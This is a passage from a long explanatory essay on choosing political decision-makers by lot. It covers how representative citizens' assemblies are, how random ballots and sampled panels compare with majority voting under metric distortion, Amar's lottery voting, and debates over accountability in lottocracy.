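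People's reasons for declining invitations suggest such biases. In a study by Vincent Jacquet, cited by Spada and Peixoto, some lacked time, put private life first or disliked public meetings. Others felt unable to contribute, felt alienated from politics or doubted that the panel would have any effect. In the debate published by Hennig and colleagues, the political scientist Sonia Bussu adds that people from disempowered communities may throw the letter away because they distrust the institution that sent it. An assembly on trust in government, or on almost any policy that depends on it, would then hear too little from the people most affected.

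In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether quotas on related traits could indirectly correct such gaps in concern about climate change. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and repeatedly drew panels of 40. Under a simple random draw, on average about 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to different people for the panel to match the pool's levels of concern. Quotas on seven demographic traits left this figure at 3.8, and adding party quotas reduced it only to 3.6. A direct quota on climate concern reduced it to 1.4.

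This experiment compared panels with the pool, so it measured chance variation in the draw and did not test whether the respondents were typical of the British public. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a panel with the right mix of ages, regions and parties will also have the right mix of opinions.

Quotas for individual traits also don't control how those traits are combined. A panel of 40 could meet its quotas of 20 women and 20 people under 45 even if every woman on it were under 45 and every man were 45 or older. Setting a quota for each combination soon becomes impossible. Spada and Peixoto calculate that four traits with five categories each, plus two genders, produce 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations. Even if all the combinations were equally common, a panel would need 1,250 members to include one person from each.

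### The critics and the practitioners

Spada and Peixoto conclude that organisers should stop justifying these panels by claiming that they represent the population. They cite the panels' small size, incomplete lists and refusals. They also argue that panel members, unlike people answering a survey, influence one another, so one persuasive member might change the result. To learn what the whole public would conclude after deliberating, organisers would have to run several panels independently and combine their conclusions.

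Using several panels would be expensive and would bring back an earlier difficulty. If each panel ranks the same options, combining the rankings requires a rule, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule with the panels in place of voters. If each panel develops its own options, the panels have no common list to rank.

Kyle Redman, who designs assemblies for the newDemocracy Foundation in Australia, replied to an earlier version of the critique in Redman, Spada and Peixoto (2023), *How representative is it really?*. His panels adopt a proposal only if at least 80 per cent of members support it, a threshold that guides from the OECD and the United Nations also recommend. He argues that such a large majority makes up for the uncertainty of a small sample.

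The 80 per cent threshold protects against an unlucky draw but offers little protection against self-selection. If the public is evenly divided and members keep their original opinions, the chance that at least 32 of 40 members support a proposal is less than one in 10,000. But if supporters in that public volunteer four times as often as opponents, they make up 80 per cent of the pool, and the panel will pass the proposal more often than not. Spada and Peixoto add that pressure to reach such a threshold may favour shallow agreement and the status quo.

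Redman recommends persuading more people to accept by paying them properly and giving panels real influence. One of his proposals offered 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. He pointed to Ireland, where governments have acted on assemblies' advice and acceptance was above 10 per cent. The later figures in the table above weaken this argument, since Ireland's rates were 10 and 7.5 per cent while Georgia, with almost no experience of assemblies, reached 44 per cent. Even compulsion might not make panels representative. Spada and Peixoto note that American juries, for which service is mandatory, often still have too many white, older and more educated members.

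Redman accepts that panels are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative", but maintains that they do better than ordinary consultations, which attract people with time and strong opinions. This is probably true of typical cases, but organisers of panels also spend much more on recruitment, so the lottery may not fully explain the difference. *New publication*, a page on Peixoto's blog DemocracySpot, mentions the only direct comparison he and Spada knew of, between a process with random invitations and a similar one open to all. The comparison found little difference in how inclusive they were.

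Overstating how representative a panel is may also do harm. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a panel could make a decision seem considerably more legitimate, but even small biases in the panel's membership greatly reduced this benefit, and larger ones could remove it.

### Resembling the public and acting for it

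Even a panel that matched the population perfectly would represent it in only one sense. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between indicative and responsive representation. Indicative representatives resemble the people they represent, so their decisions suggest what those people would decide. Responsive representatives act on other people's wishes and adjust when those wishes change. A 30-year-old nurse on a panel resembles other young nurses, but they did not authorise her to speak for them and cannot remove her if she ignores them.

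People may also care more about other kinds of resemblance than about age or education. Kalayci and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom which of two imaginary panel members would represent them better. In a general assembly, sharing a party mattered more than sharing any demographic trait. In a climate assembly, party mattered most, followed by concern about climate change and then demographics. When the researchers asked 576 respondents what else would help, the most common suggestions concerned how members behave, such as whether they listen and keep an open mind.

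The survey does not show that organisers should drop demographic quotas. It asked who would represent the respondent personally, whereas quotas are meant to ensure that the panel as a whole hears from different parts of society. One respondent drew this distinction, doubting that gender or ethnicity mattered for personal representation but wanting all groups to be present.

Deliberation widens the gap between the two senses of representation. Spada and Peixoto recount the philosopher Cristina Lafont's argument that once members change their minds, their conclusions no longer represent what the public thinks. After the Australian deliberative poll, for instance, participants had different favourites from people who had stayed at home. Defenders such as James Fishkin answer that a panel should show what the public would think after hearing the arguments, not what it thinks now. That aim is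 coherent, but it makes the claim to represent the public much harder to check, because the rest of the public never goes through the same process.

Some supporters therefore defend the lottery as a way to stop organised groups from dominating, even if the people selected are not a perfect sample of the public. DemocracySpot describes an online forum where members of the public could vote on questions for President Obama. After a campaign by a pro-legalisation group, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalising marijuana. Random selection would have prevented this organised minority from crowding out everyone else.

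In the debate published by Hennig and colleagues, the political scientist Samuel Bagg similarly treats lotteries as a safeguard against corruption. Even a panel too small to represent the public can be hard for powerful groups to capture, because they cannot choose its members. But they can try to influence members after the draw, so Bagg thinks randomly chosen citizens are better suited to limited oversight tasks than to writing laws.

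## How random ballots and sampled panels compare with majority voting on outcomes

In Brandt's example of three voters, two of whom prefer a to b, a voter's average chance of satisfaction is 2/3 under majority rule and 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 under a random ballot. The random ballot does worse on average because it sometimes satisfies only the third voter, who has no chance under majority rule.

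With two options, the random ballot lowers average satisfaction by (1 − p)(2p − 1) compared with majority voting, where p is the share of voters in the majority. This loss is zero for an even split or a unanimous group and is largest, at 1/8, when three quarters of the voters agree. The loss is smaller with a panel. If two thirds of a large population prefer a, a random panel of three chooses a with probability 20/27, which gives an average satisfaction of about 0.58. With 101 members, the average is almost exactly the 2/3 that majority voting gives.

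Over many decisions, everyone does better with majority rule than with random ballots if different people form the majority each time. If the same people are always outvoted, as in the example of colleagues choosing a restaurant, the random ballot makes them better off and the others worse off.

### Long shots and lost compromises

With more than two options, a random ballot can choose one that nearly everybody considers the worst. If one voter in 1,000 wants to close a town's only hospital, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this voter's ballot will be drawn and the hospital will close. If the town settled 200 questions this way, each with one such voter in 1,000, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one would be decided by that voter's ballot.

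Head-to-head majority votes guard against this, because an option that most voters rank last loses to every other option. Plurality voting can elect such an option. Suppose 35 per cent of voters support z, 33 per cent support x and 32 per cent support y, and the supporters of x and y all rank z last. Plurality voting is certain to elect z, while a random ballot elects z only 35 per cent of the time.

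The random ballot also never chooses a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose a town can build a library at kilometre 0, 1 or 2 along a straight road. Fifty residents live at 0.4, fifty at 1.6 and one at 1, and each prefers the nearest site. The middle site wins both of its head-to-head votes by 51 to 50, but a random ballot selects it with probability 1/101. Without the one resident who lives there, a random ballot would never select it. The residents' total distance to the library is 60 kilometres for the middle site and 101 kilometres for either of the others, so the random ballot nearly always picks a site that requires 68 per cent more travel.

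### Metric distortion

Computer scientists have turned this kind of comparison into a general score for voting rules. They treat voters and options as points in a space, which could be a map, a political spectrum or a space with many dimensions. Voters rank nearer options higher, and the best option is the one with the smallest total distance to all the voters.

A voting rule uses voters' rankings of the options but not the distances between voters and options. The rule can be judged by comparing the voters' total distance from the option it chooses with their total distance from the best option. Its metric distortion is the highest possible ratio of the first total to the second, across all elections and all positions that fit the ballots. For rules that use chance, the first total is averaged over the draw. A rule that always chose the best option would have a distortion of 1.

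An example adapted from *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) shows why no fixed rule can score below 3. Ten voters divide evenly between sites X and Y, which are 2 kilometres apart. Suppose X's five supporters live at X, and Y's five live halfway between the sites, a few steps nearer to Y. The total distance is about 5 kilometres for X and 15 for Y. If Y's supporters instead lived at Y and X's lived halfway, the ballots would be the same but the totals would be swapped. A fixed rule must pick the same site in both cases, so its total distance can be three times the minimum. The random ballot picks each site half the time, so its average total is 10 kilometres in both cases, or twice the minimum. No other lottery has a better worst case here.

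The random ballot does worse than majority voting when voters nearly agree. If 99 of 100 voters live at X and one lives halfway, just nearer to Y, the voters' total distance is 1 kilometre to X and 199 to Y. A majority vote picks X. The random ballot picks Y once in 100 draws on average, which raises the expected total to 2.98 kilometres. Anshelevich and Postl prove that no case is worse, since the random ballot's distortion is 3 − 2/n with n voters and any number of options.

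For elections with two options, their general bound gives the worst possible ratio for each split of the vote. The last column is for the weakly strategyproof rule that squares each option's votes.

| Division of the vote | Majority rule | Random ballot | In proportion to squared votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60–40 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| 75–25 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
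| 90–10 | 1.22 | 2.80 | 1.22 |
| 99–1 | 1.02 | 2.98 | 1.02 |

The random ballot has a better worst-case guarantee than majority rule only if the majority is smaller than about 62 per cent. Making each option's chance of winning proportional to the square of its votes keeps the benefit of chance in close contests and removes most of the harm in lopsided ones.

The worst cases involve voters who are nearly indifferent between their first choice and the best option. The random ballot's limit falls from 3 to 2.5 if every voter's favourite is at most half as far away as their second choice. It falls to 2 if every voter's favourite is at their own position, as when committee members elect one of themselves and each ranks themselves first.

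### The search for a better rule

Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* how researchers found the best fixed rules. In 2015 the lowest known distortion was 5, for a rule that elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a fixed rule can reach 3. Plurality Veto, a simpler rule with the same guarantee, followed in 2022. Each candidate starts with one point for every first-place vote, and the voters take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has points. The last candidate to lose a point wins.

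The random ballot therefore matches the best fixed rule in the worst case, even though it uses only first choices. Plurality voting uses the same information, but its distortion has no upper limit. Like the random ballot, the fixed rule Plurality Veto never elects a compromise candidate who is nobody's first choice.

A rule can get its distortion substantially below 3 only if it uses chance and sometimes chooses an option that nobody ranks first. It also needs more information than the vote shares for each pair of options, which is why maximal lotteries also have a distortion of 3. Charikar and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, reached 2.753 by combining maximal lotteries with a rule that draws a voter and picks that voter's favourite from a restricted list.

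That record stood until August 2026, when two independent papers lowered it to 2.5. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) soon lowered it to 2.1441. In September, Cai, Frank and colleagues reached 2.1248, with a proof whose main ideas came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No rule can do better than 2.11264, so little room for improvement remains.

The newest rules extend the game behind maximal lotteries. One player draws two options from a lottery, the opponent names a third, and a randomly drawn voter picks their favourite of the three. A lottery is stable if the opponent's option wins at most a third of the time, whichever option the opponent names. The group then draws its winner once from a stable lottery. This rule has a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33. In the running example with five voters, it gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.556, 0.306 and 0.138. If the first player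 draws more options, the lottery moves towards the random ballot, because the drawn options are more likely to include the voter's favourite. The record-setting rule replaces the fixed number of draws with a more flexible formula.

Few voters could check such a calculation. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, look for a more transparent method. They show that an equal-chance draw from a short list of candidates can achieve distortion below 3, and that the list need not grow with the size of the election. Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proves that two candidates are enough if their chances may differ. But both results guarantee only some fixed improvement on 3, which could be tiny.

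### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

Metric distortion measures a rule's worst case rather than its typical performance. When there is a Condorcet winner, a rule that always elects it may have the same limit of 3 as the random ballot, but in the town where 99 of 100 people live at X, it always picks the right site. Cai, Frank and colleagues reply that the space in which voters are placed is only a device. They take the guarantee as evidence that a rule does not behave unreasonably, because it holds for every arrangement of voters that fits the ballots. This is a fair defence of the measure as a safety check, but it is no reason to expect two rules with the same score to do equally well in practice.

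The average over the draw also hides risk. The figure of 2.98 in that town combines 99 perfect results with one that is 199 times as bad as the best possible one. The average may matter most when the group can soon reverse its choice, but most people would want to know about the bad draw if the choice were permanent.

Adding up voters' distances from the result also requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which Arrow thought had no clear meaning. Suppose X and Y are 2 kilometres apart. Of 100 voters, 60 live halfway between them and slightly prefer Y, while the other 40 live at X. Majority rule picks Y, although the voters' distances to Y total 140 kilometres, against 60 for X. This counts as a failure under metric distortion because the majority's faint preference has overridden the minority's strong one. That makes sense for a library, because we can measure how far away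 people live, but nobody can say whose position is further from the result in a dispute about abortion or religion. The total also does not show whether the same people lose out every time.

### Panels of different sizes

Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, apply metric distortion to panels chosen by lot. They assume a panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members, and examine that option's total distance from the whole population. In one example, three options have total distances of 101, 39 and 49 from a population of ten people. A random panel of two picks these options with probabilities 17/45, 18/45 and 10/45, so the average total distance is 64.6, or 1.66 times the minimum.

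If everyone in a population of n has the same chance of a seat, a panel of k members has a distortion of at most 3 − 2k/n. A panel of one is a random ballot. In a population of a million, the limit is 2.999998 for a random ballot and 2.9998 for a panel of 100, so the other 99 members seem to make almost no difference.

But a panel can do that badly only if there are a great many options. In one example, a panel of two is drawn from five citizens. Each of the ten possible pairs has its own option, at a distance of 3 from both members and 9 from the other three citizens. A compromise option is just over 3 from everybody. Every panel picks its own option, for a total distance of 2 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 33, while the compromise would total just over 15. The ratio is just under 2.2, the limit for this case. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) uses a similar example to show that holding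 more panels would not help. Even if every possible small group picks its own best option and a further rule combines their choices, the distortion can still be 3, because no group proposes the compromise.

With a limited number of options, larger panels do much better. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a panel drawn with equal chances can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best option if its size is of the order of ln(m/ε)/ε², where m is the number of options. The size of the population does not matter. The constants in their proof give these sufficient sizes:

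| Average cost at most | Members, for 3 options | Members, for 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the minimum | 78 | 93 |
| 1.5 times the minimum | 339 | 399 |
| 1.1 times the minimum | 10,464 | 11,970 |

An assembly of about 100 people therefore has only a weak guarantee. It probably does far better in practice, because the guarantee must hold for every possible arrangement. When Caragiannis and colleagues drew panels of up to 40 from survey data on 2,498 Austrians, using shared characteristics to estimate distances, the average ratio quickly approached 1 as the panels grew.

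The panels' low figures depend on successful deliberation, so they do not show that panels beat elections. In this model, the panel somehow knows which option is best for its members, whereas the voting rule uses only rankings and cannot guarantee a distortion below 3 without chance. If the whole electorate had the panel's ability, its distortion would be exactly 1. If the panel's members merely vote on their rankings, a larger panel brings the guarantee close to that of the voting rule they use. The lottery only makes it possible to deliberate with fewer people.

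In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) doubt that panels always reach the best decision for their members, who may lack time or act strategically. They study groups that divide a budget among projects, which can be done in infinitely many ways. Suppose, for example, that a panel's choice leaves its members with at most twice the lowest average dissatisfaction possible. If the panel is large enough, the same choice leaves the population with at most about twice its own lowest average. The panel size needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects.

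An unlucky panel can still choose badly. Suppose 10 people in a population of 1,000 want option a, the other 990 want option b, and each person loses 1 unit of welfare if the option they don't want is chosen. If the ten who want a fill a panel of ten, the total loss is 990 instead of 10, or 99 times the minimum. But those ten people would get most of the seats in fewer than one draw in ten billion.

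But equal chances alone do not prevent bad draws. If a coin toss decides which half of the population fills the whole panel, everyone has a 1/2 chance of serving, but the distortion can be close to 2 even with two options and a very large panel. Fair Greedy Capture spreads the seats out. For a panel of k members, it finds the tightest cluster containing a kth of the population, draws one person from it, sets the cluster aside and repeats. Everyone still has the same chance of serving, and no panel of three or more can choose an option with a distortion above 127. That limit is high, but it does not grow with the population. Like the method for rotating panels, Fair Greedy Capture requires a measure of how similar people are.

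### Amar's lottery voting

Luck also averages out across the seats of a legislature. Under Amar's lottery voting, a ballot drawn at random in each district decides who wins its seat. Suppose a party has 40 per cent support in every one of the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives. It can expect 0.4 × 435 = 174 seats, with a standard deviation of √(435 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 10. A majority requires 218 seats, more than four standard deviations above the average, so the party's chance of winning one is roughly 1 in 100,000. In ordinary elections against a single rival with 60 per cent support in every district, it would win no seats.

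The lottery is more likely to give a majority of seats to a party with a minority of votes when the parties are close. A party with 45 per cent in every district would win a majority of seats just under 2 per cent of the time, and one with 49 per cent about a third of the time. Amar notes that the number of seats a party wins varies most when the districts are alike. If the party with 40 per cent overall had 60 per cent in half the districts and 20 per cent in the rest, the standard deviation would fall from 10.2 seats to 9.3. If it had every vote in 174 districts and none elsewhere, it would always win 174 seats.

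The legislature would still pass laws by majority vote, which removes most of the loss in average satisfaction that a random ballot causes. If 60 per cent of voters in every district support a bill and each legislator shares the view of the voter whose ballot was drawn, the chance that the bill fails is again about 1 in 100,000, compared with 40 per cent if the bill were decided by random ballot.

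Amar's main argument for the system is that it gives minorities seats in proportion to their votes without abolishing local districts. If districts had equal numbers of voters, redrawing them would not change a party's expected number of seats. Under majority rule, a party with 26 per cent of the vote could in theory win a majority of seats if its supporters were narrowly ahead in just over half the districts. Amar also expected small parties to grow, because voters would have no reason to abandon their favourite for the lesser of two evils. He thought more frequent turnover would keep legislators in touch with ordinary life.

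He rejected the method for choosing governors. If 2 per cent of people vote for eccentrics, an assembly of 50 would have one on average, who could do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse a state. He also rejected it for individual bills, because the losers could resubmit their proposal the next day. A bill with 40 per cent support would have a 92 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and its opponents could use the same tactic to repeal it. A ban on resubmission would be hard to enforce, since someone would have to decide how many changes make a bill new.

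Amar saw drawbacks even for legislatures. Legislators from small parties would seldom win again, so they would have less experience than their colleagues, and some might neglect their own voters to attract more support. People might also vote for themselves hoping to win a seat, which would turn the election into a pure lottery. He suggested leaving out the ballots for any candidate with less than about 1 per cent of the vote, which would also exclude the most extreme long shots. He had no solution for convincing the public that nobody had rigged the draw.

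## Accountability without re-election

Under Amar's lottery voting, legislators still need people's ballots, and those who serve their districts well can hope to win again. Members of a panel chosen by lot leave when their term ends, whether they governed well or badly. This matters little if the panel only gives advice, but some philosophers propose lottocracy, a system in which panels replace elected legislatures. Critics object that nobody could hold such rulers to account.

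Accountability covers several functions that elections serve at once. Voters authorise people to rule and can later punish them by voting them out, and candidates have to explain themselves to win votes. Jakobi's dissertation on lottocracy similarly separates sanctions, selection and justification. Choosing rulers by lot affects some of these functions more than others.

### Authorisation

In *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives*, Parker (2011) describes a shift in the meaning of political equality, from an equal chance to rule in Athens to an equal right to consent to one's rulers in modern social contract theory. Voting came to count as a way of giving that consent.

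Panel members lack this kind of consent. Pettit holds that one person represents another only with that person's authorisation, and nobody authorises the particular people drawn. He answers that citizens can authorise the draw itself. *Representation and Randomness, Part One* (2010), a blog essay, compares this to the old and strained idea of tacit consent to government. It adds that most people have never authorised any part of their political system, so elected governments would also fail a test that requires authorisation.

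A referendum on whether to set up a panel would make the consent explicit. But voters would approve only a procedure, whereas in an election they also choose a political direction. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati argue that when voters choose between parties and programmes, they set the limits within which their representatives must work until the next election. Selection by lot takes this choice away, and later checks on the members do not restore it.

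The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has an especially detailed plan for governing without elections. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny's review of Guerrero's 2024 book, describes how it would work in the United States. Twenty federal legislatures would each deal with one area of policy, such as access to clean water. Each would have 450 members, chosen by lot for three-year terms, with 150 replaced each year. Kolodny calculates that at any time about 99.997 per cent of citizens would have no direct influence on policy.

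*Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026) recounts Guerrero's reply that each citizen would have about a 12 per cent chance of serving in some lottery-selected body during their lifetime, which he considers more meaningful than the tiny chance of deciding an election. Most of this service would have to be in bodies other than the twenty federal legislatures, which together would take 3,000 new members a year. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so a person's lifetime chance of a federal seat would be less than one in 1,000.

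The reply also compares the influence of single individuals, whereas Lafont and Urbinati are concerned with what voters do together. If ten million people want a new government, they can vote one in at the next election, even though none of them decides the result alone. Under lottocracy they have no equivalent option.

### Punishing rulers and hearing their reasons

Landa and Pevnick (2020) point out in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that elections restrain officials in two ways. Voters can replace a bad representative with someone they expect to be better, and the prospect of being replaced gives representatives a reason to behave well. When a panel is chosen by lot, citizens can still criticise it or protest against its decisions, but they never vote on its performance.

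The Athenians filled most public offices by lot and still punished officials. The assembly and the courts monitored them, any citizen could call for a vote to remove them, and at the end of their term they had to give an account of what they had done. Parker mentions these devices in arguing that accountability does not depend on elections. Modern designers of sortition systems can choose from similar devices.

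| Device | What it restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | An explanation of the decision | Any penalty if the reasons are bad |
| Audits during and after the term | Punishment for bribery | Bad decisions that members make honestly |
| Recall vote | Removal from office | A choice of successor |
| Short terms | A limit on how long one group holds power | Any reward for doing well |
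| Review by a second panel or a referendum | A chance to overturn the decision | Any penalty for those who made it |

The row on recall shows that these devices don't let voters choose who serves next. Voters who recall an elected mayor can look for an unusually good replacement. When voters recall a panel member, the replacement is drawn from the same population as before, so they can remove a very bad member but can't seek out a very good one.

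Landa and Pevnick argue that severe penalties for members' decisions, such as prosecution or public disgrace, would also lead many people to refuse to serve. Those who accepted would tend to be bolder, keener on fame and more confident in their abilities than those who refused, even if the two groups matched in age, sex and education. Compulsory service would solve this problem, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict individual freedom too much and compare it to *The Hunger Games*.

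Explanation looks easier to restore because it does not require a threat. In *Lottocracy and deliberative accountability*, Buchstein proposes a concept of accountability based on deliberation to remedy some shortcomings of the traditional one. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge likewise argues that accountability can mean giving an account, for instance in a public report, and need not involve punishment.

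Members of citizens' assemblies may need more than goodwill to explain their decisions to the public. *The Oasis and the Mirage*, by Pénigaud de Mourgues, draws on first-hand observation of two national citizens' conventions in France, one on climate policy and the other on the end of life. Members often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds or supported a proposal, and they quickly forgot their reasons, though some members of the second convention wrote a manifesto addressed to their fellow citizens. Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks a different design could encourage members to give reasons that matter to outsiders, but doubts that the public would find plain arguments as persuasive as the polished ones of political parties.

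### Lafont on blind deference

Lafont thinks a law is democratically legitimate only if the people who must obey it can endorse it for reasons they find acceptable. She argues that if a panel makes the law and nobody else can change it, everyone else has to give the panel "blind deference". In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she examines two reasons citizens might have to defer and rejects both.

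One reason to defer to the panel is that it has studied the question and is more likely to be right. Lafont answers that if only the quality of the decision matters, the members need not resemble the public. Organisers could add foreign experts, or exclude people who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they select a jury. It is also hard to see why the public should vote in general elections or referendums if its uninformed opinion deserves no special weight. Guerrero accepts this conclusion for legislative elections, so it is mainly a problem for people who want to keep elections alongside powerful panels.

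The other reason for trusting a panel, that its members are people like us and so will decide as we would have, does not help a citizen when the panel is divided. Suppose it votes by 60 to 40 to raise the retirement age. A citizen who was not on it can't tell which side they would have joined, since the 40 heard the same evidence as the 60. Lafont compares this to advice from campaign groups, where someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. The citizen could read the panel's papers and decide whether its majority was right, but would then be relying on their own judgement instead of the panel's.

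Pénigaud de Mourgues replies that elected parliaments also claim both to reflect the range of opinion in society and to improve on it, and nobody calls this a contradiction. Voters who lose an election also have to obey a majority they do not trust, but they can spend the next few years trying to replace it. Under lottocracy they can only try to change public opinion and wait for the next draw. If they succeed, a large panel would include more members who start out on their side, but the panel might still change its mind while deliberating.

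The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a more practical answer in *Open Democracy* (2020), where she combines panels with rights for everyone else, including the right to put an issue on the agenda and to demand a referendum on a law. Citizens who can overturn a decision are not deferring blindly. This meets Lafont's objection for decisions that can go to a referendum, but only by returning the final decision to a mass vote.

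Guerrero defends deference more directly, with a story that Greene retells. A few passengers escape a plane crash unhurt and have to make decisions for all the survivors. They owe this position to nobody, so they are free to do what seems best. The story explains why people chosen by chance might feel responsible for others. It does not show why the others should have no say, because the injured passengers cannot take part in the decisions, whereas citizens can vote.

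Lafont also argues that governing without the public's agreement will not work. In the debate published by Hennig and colleagues, she gives the example of a pandemic. A panel can pass a law on masks or vaccines, but the law achieves little unless millions of people comply. Persuading the panel's members does not persuade anyone else, so someone still has to persuade the public.

Lafont makes a similar point in her answer to Pettit on criminal sentencing. Pettit fears that after one shocking crime, politicians will win votes by calling for harsher sentences, even if these do not reduce crime. He would give the issue to a commission of experts and representative citizens. Lafont contrasts the United States, where the death penalty remains in dispute, with Europe, where most people firmly reject it and no politician could easily bring it back. She argues that public debate has protected European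 policy, while a commission that bypassed the public would leave the issue unsettled and invite a backlash.

This is a good argument about laws that require many people to change their behaviour, or that politicians can easily exploit. It is weaker for decisions that officials can carry out by themselves. In California, for instance, a commission chosen partly by lot from people who meet set qualifications draws the electoral districts, as Dimitri Courant notes in a chapter of Gastil and Wright's *Legislature by Lot* (2019).

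### What members gain by serving the public

Landa and Pevnick ask what officials would gain by using their power well, leaving aside whether ordinary citizens are competent to govern.

In a large electorate, one vote almost never changes the result, so a voter has little reason to spend weeks studying trade policy. A legislator's vote counts for far more, which gives the legislator more reason to study but also something valuable to sell. Legislators chosen by lot have this power without an elected legislator's need to please the voters.

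Members of a panel chosen by lot leave office on a fixed date whatever they do, so a later job offer may be the most valuable thing they can get from their time in office. An industry group known for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators who helped it could influence them without promising anything in advance. Elected legislators who want to stay in office can help such a group only so far before their voters object. Panel members might also vote themselves higher salaries and pensions. Even a panel that mirrored the public perfectly could act this way, because holding office gives its members an interest that other citizens do not share.

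Defenders of panels can point to the members' sense of duty. In *Open Democracy*, Landemore reports that 65 per cent of the French climate convention's members said they did not speak only for themselves. Pénigaud de Mourgues, however, reports that most members who answered a questionnaire said they represented themselves or people like them. Members also formed strong emotional bonds, tried to include every point of view and disliked divisive procedures such as majority votes. People in such a group may well feel answerable to one another.

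That would probably discourage laziness and open selfishness, but it would not stop a member from reaching a private understanding with a future employer, or the panel from approving a pay rise that every member wanted. It is also unclear whether the bonds would last. Landa and Pevnick argue that discussion in existing panels goes well partly because so little depends on what any one member does. Once a panel makes binding law, outsiders have a reason to try to influence its members.

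Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, also doubts that replacing elections would improve policy. Officials who want to be re-elected have to find out what citizens care about and perform at least minimally well, while people chosen by lot face no such pressure. Umbers expects wealthy groups to lobby panels successfully because the members would be inexperienced. He would rather reduce the influence of money on elections through campaign finance rules and compulsory voting. He adds that elections give people regular occasions to speak, organise and campaign, and worries that governments could restrict these liberties more easily without elections.

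In his essay *The lottocracy*, Guerrero replies that elections do not provide the accountability his critics want to protect. Voters can hold representatives to account only if they know what those representatives are doing and whether it is good for them. Most voters have no time to learn this about banking rules or military contracts, so the affected industries usually get what they want on such issues. On a UVA Law podcast, he described voters as "blindly lashing out", replacing one set of politicians with another without solving the problem.

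Landa and Pevnick answer that voters do not need to understand a policy to judge its results. Someone who knows nothing about monetary policy can notice that prices have doubled. Voters who pay little attention to policy debates and judge only by results may even get better policies, because their representatives gain nothing from popular but harmful measures. Judging by results works for inflation but less well for flood defences, whose value may not become clear for decades. Guerrero argues that elections push politicians to neglect such long-term problems.

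Guerrero criticises elections as they work now, especially in the United States, while Landa and Pevnick defend a well-designed electoral system and admit that existing ones fall short. Guerrero argues persuasively that voters' control is weak on complicated subjects, but weak control may still be better than none. Kolodny points out that Guerrero's safeguards against rewarding members with jobs after they leave could also apply to elected politicians.

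Guerrero also replies by distinguishing political accountability, which lets citizens remove officials, from moral accountability, which requires officials to answer for how they treat others. He thinks the moral kind is the valuable one and that panels can have it too. Greene objects that the two often work together, since people who can lose their position have more reason to take their obligations seriously. Researchers can measure whether the threat of losing office changes behaviour.

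### What re-election achieves

Brazil offers an unusually clear test. Its mayors may serve no more than two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can run again. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing their spending of federal money. The lottery prevented officials from steering the auditors towards their opponents. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports from nearly 500 municipalities to measure how much money had gone missing.

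Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who could not. Mayors in their second term might differ in other ways, since they have more experience and have already won twice. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared places where the sitting mayor narrowly won re-election with places where the sitting mayor narrowly lost to a newcomer, and the difference remained.

The gap was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This suggests that courts can partly replace elections as a check on corruption, which supports the case for using audits and prosecutions to control a panel. It also suggests that a panel would be riskier in countries with weak courts.

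In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters often punish politicians for events that no government controls. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they estimate reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points that autumn. Landa and Pevnick cite later studies, including one by Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, that raise serious doubts about this evidence.

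Even if Achen and Bartels are right that voters punished Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks in 1916, re-election can still encourage good conduct. Suppose a mayor has a 60 per cent chance of re-election after an honest term and a 50 per cent chance after a corrupt one. If a flood lowers both figures by ten points, honesty still raises the mayor's chances by ten points. Some good mayors will lose their jobs because of the flood, but mayors will still have an incentive to behave well. That incentive disappears only if a mayor's conduct has no effect on how people vote.

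Neither body of research tests a panel. Panel members and mayors in their last term are alike in that they cannot seek re-election, but they differ in other ways. A second-term mayor has won two campaigns, may owe favours to donors and party colleagues, and may hope for a higher office. A panel member owes no campaign favours and shares power with dozens or hundreds of others. The Brazilian study measures what happens when an elected politician loses the chance of re-election. Choosing by lot also changes who holds office and how they got there, which could make corruption more or less common.

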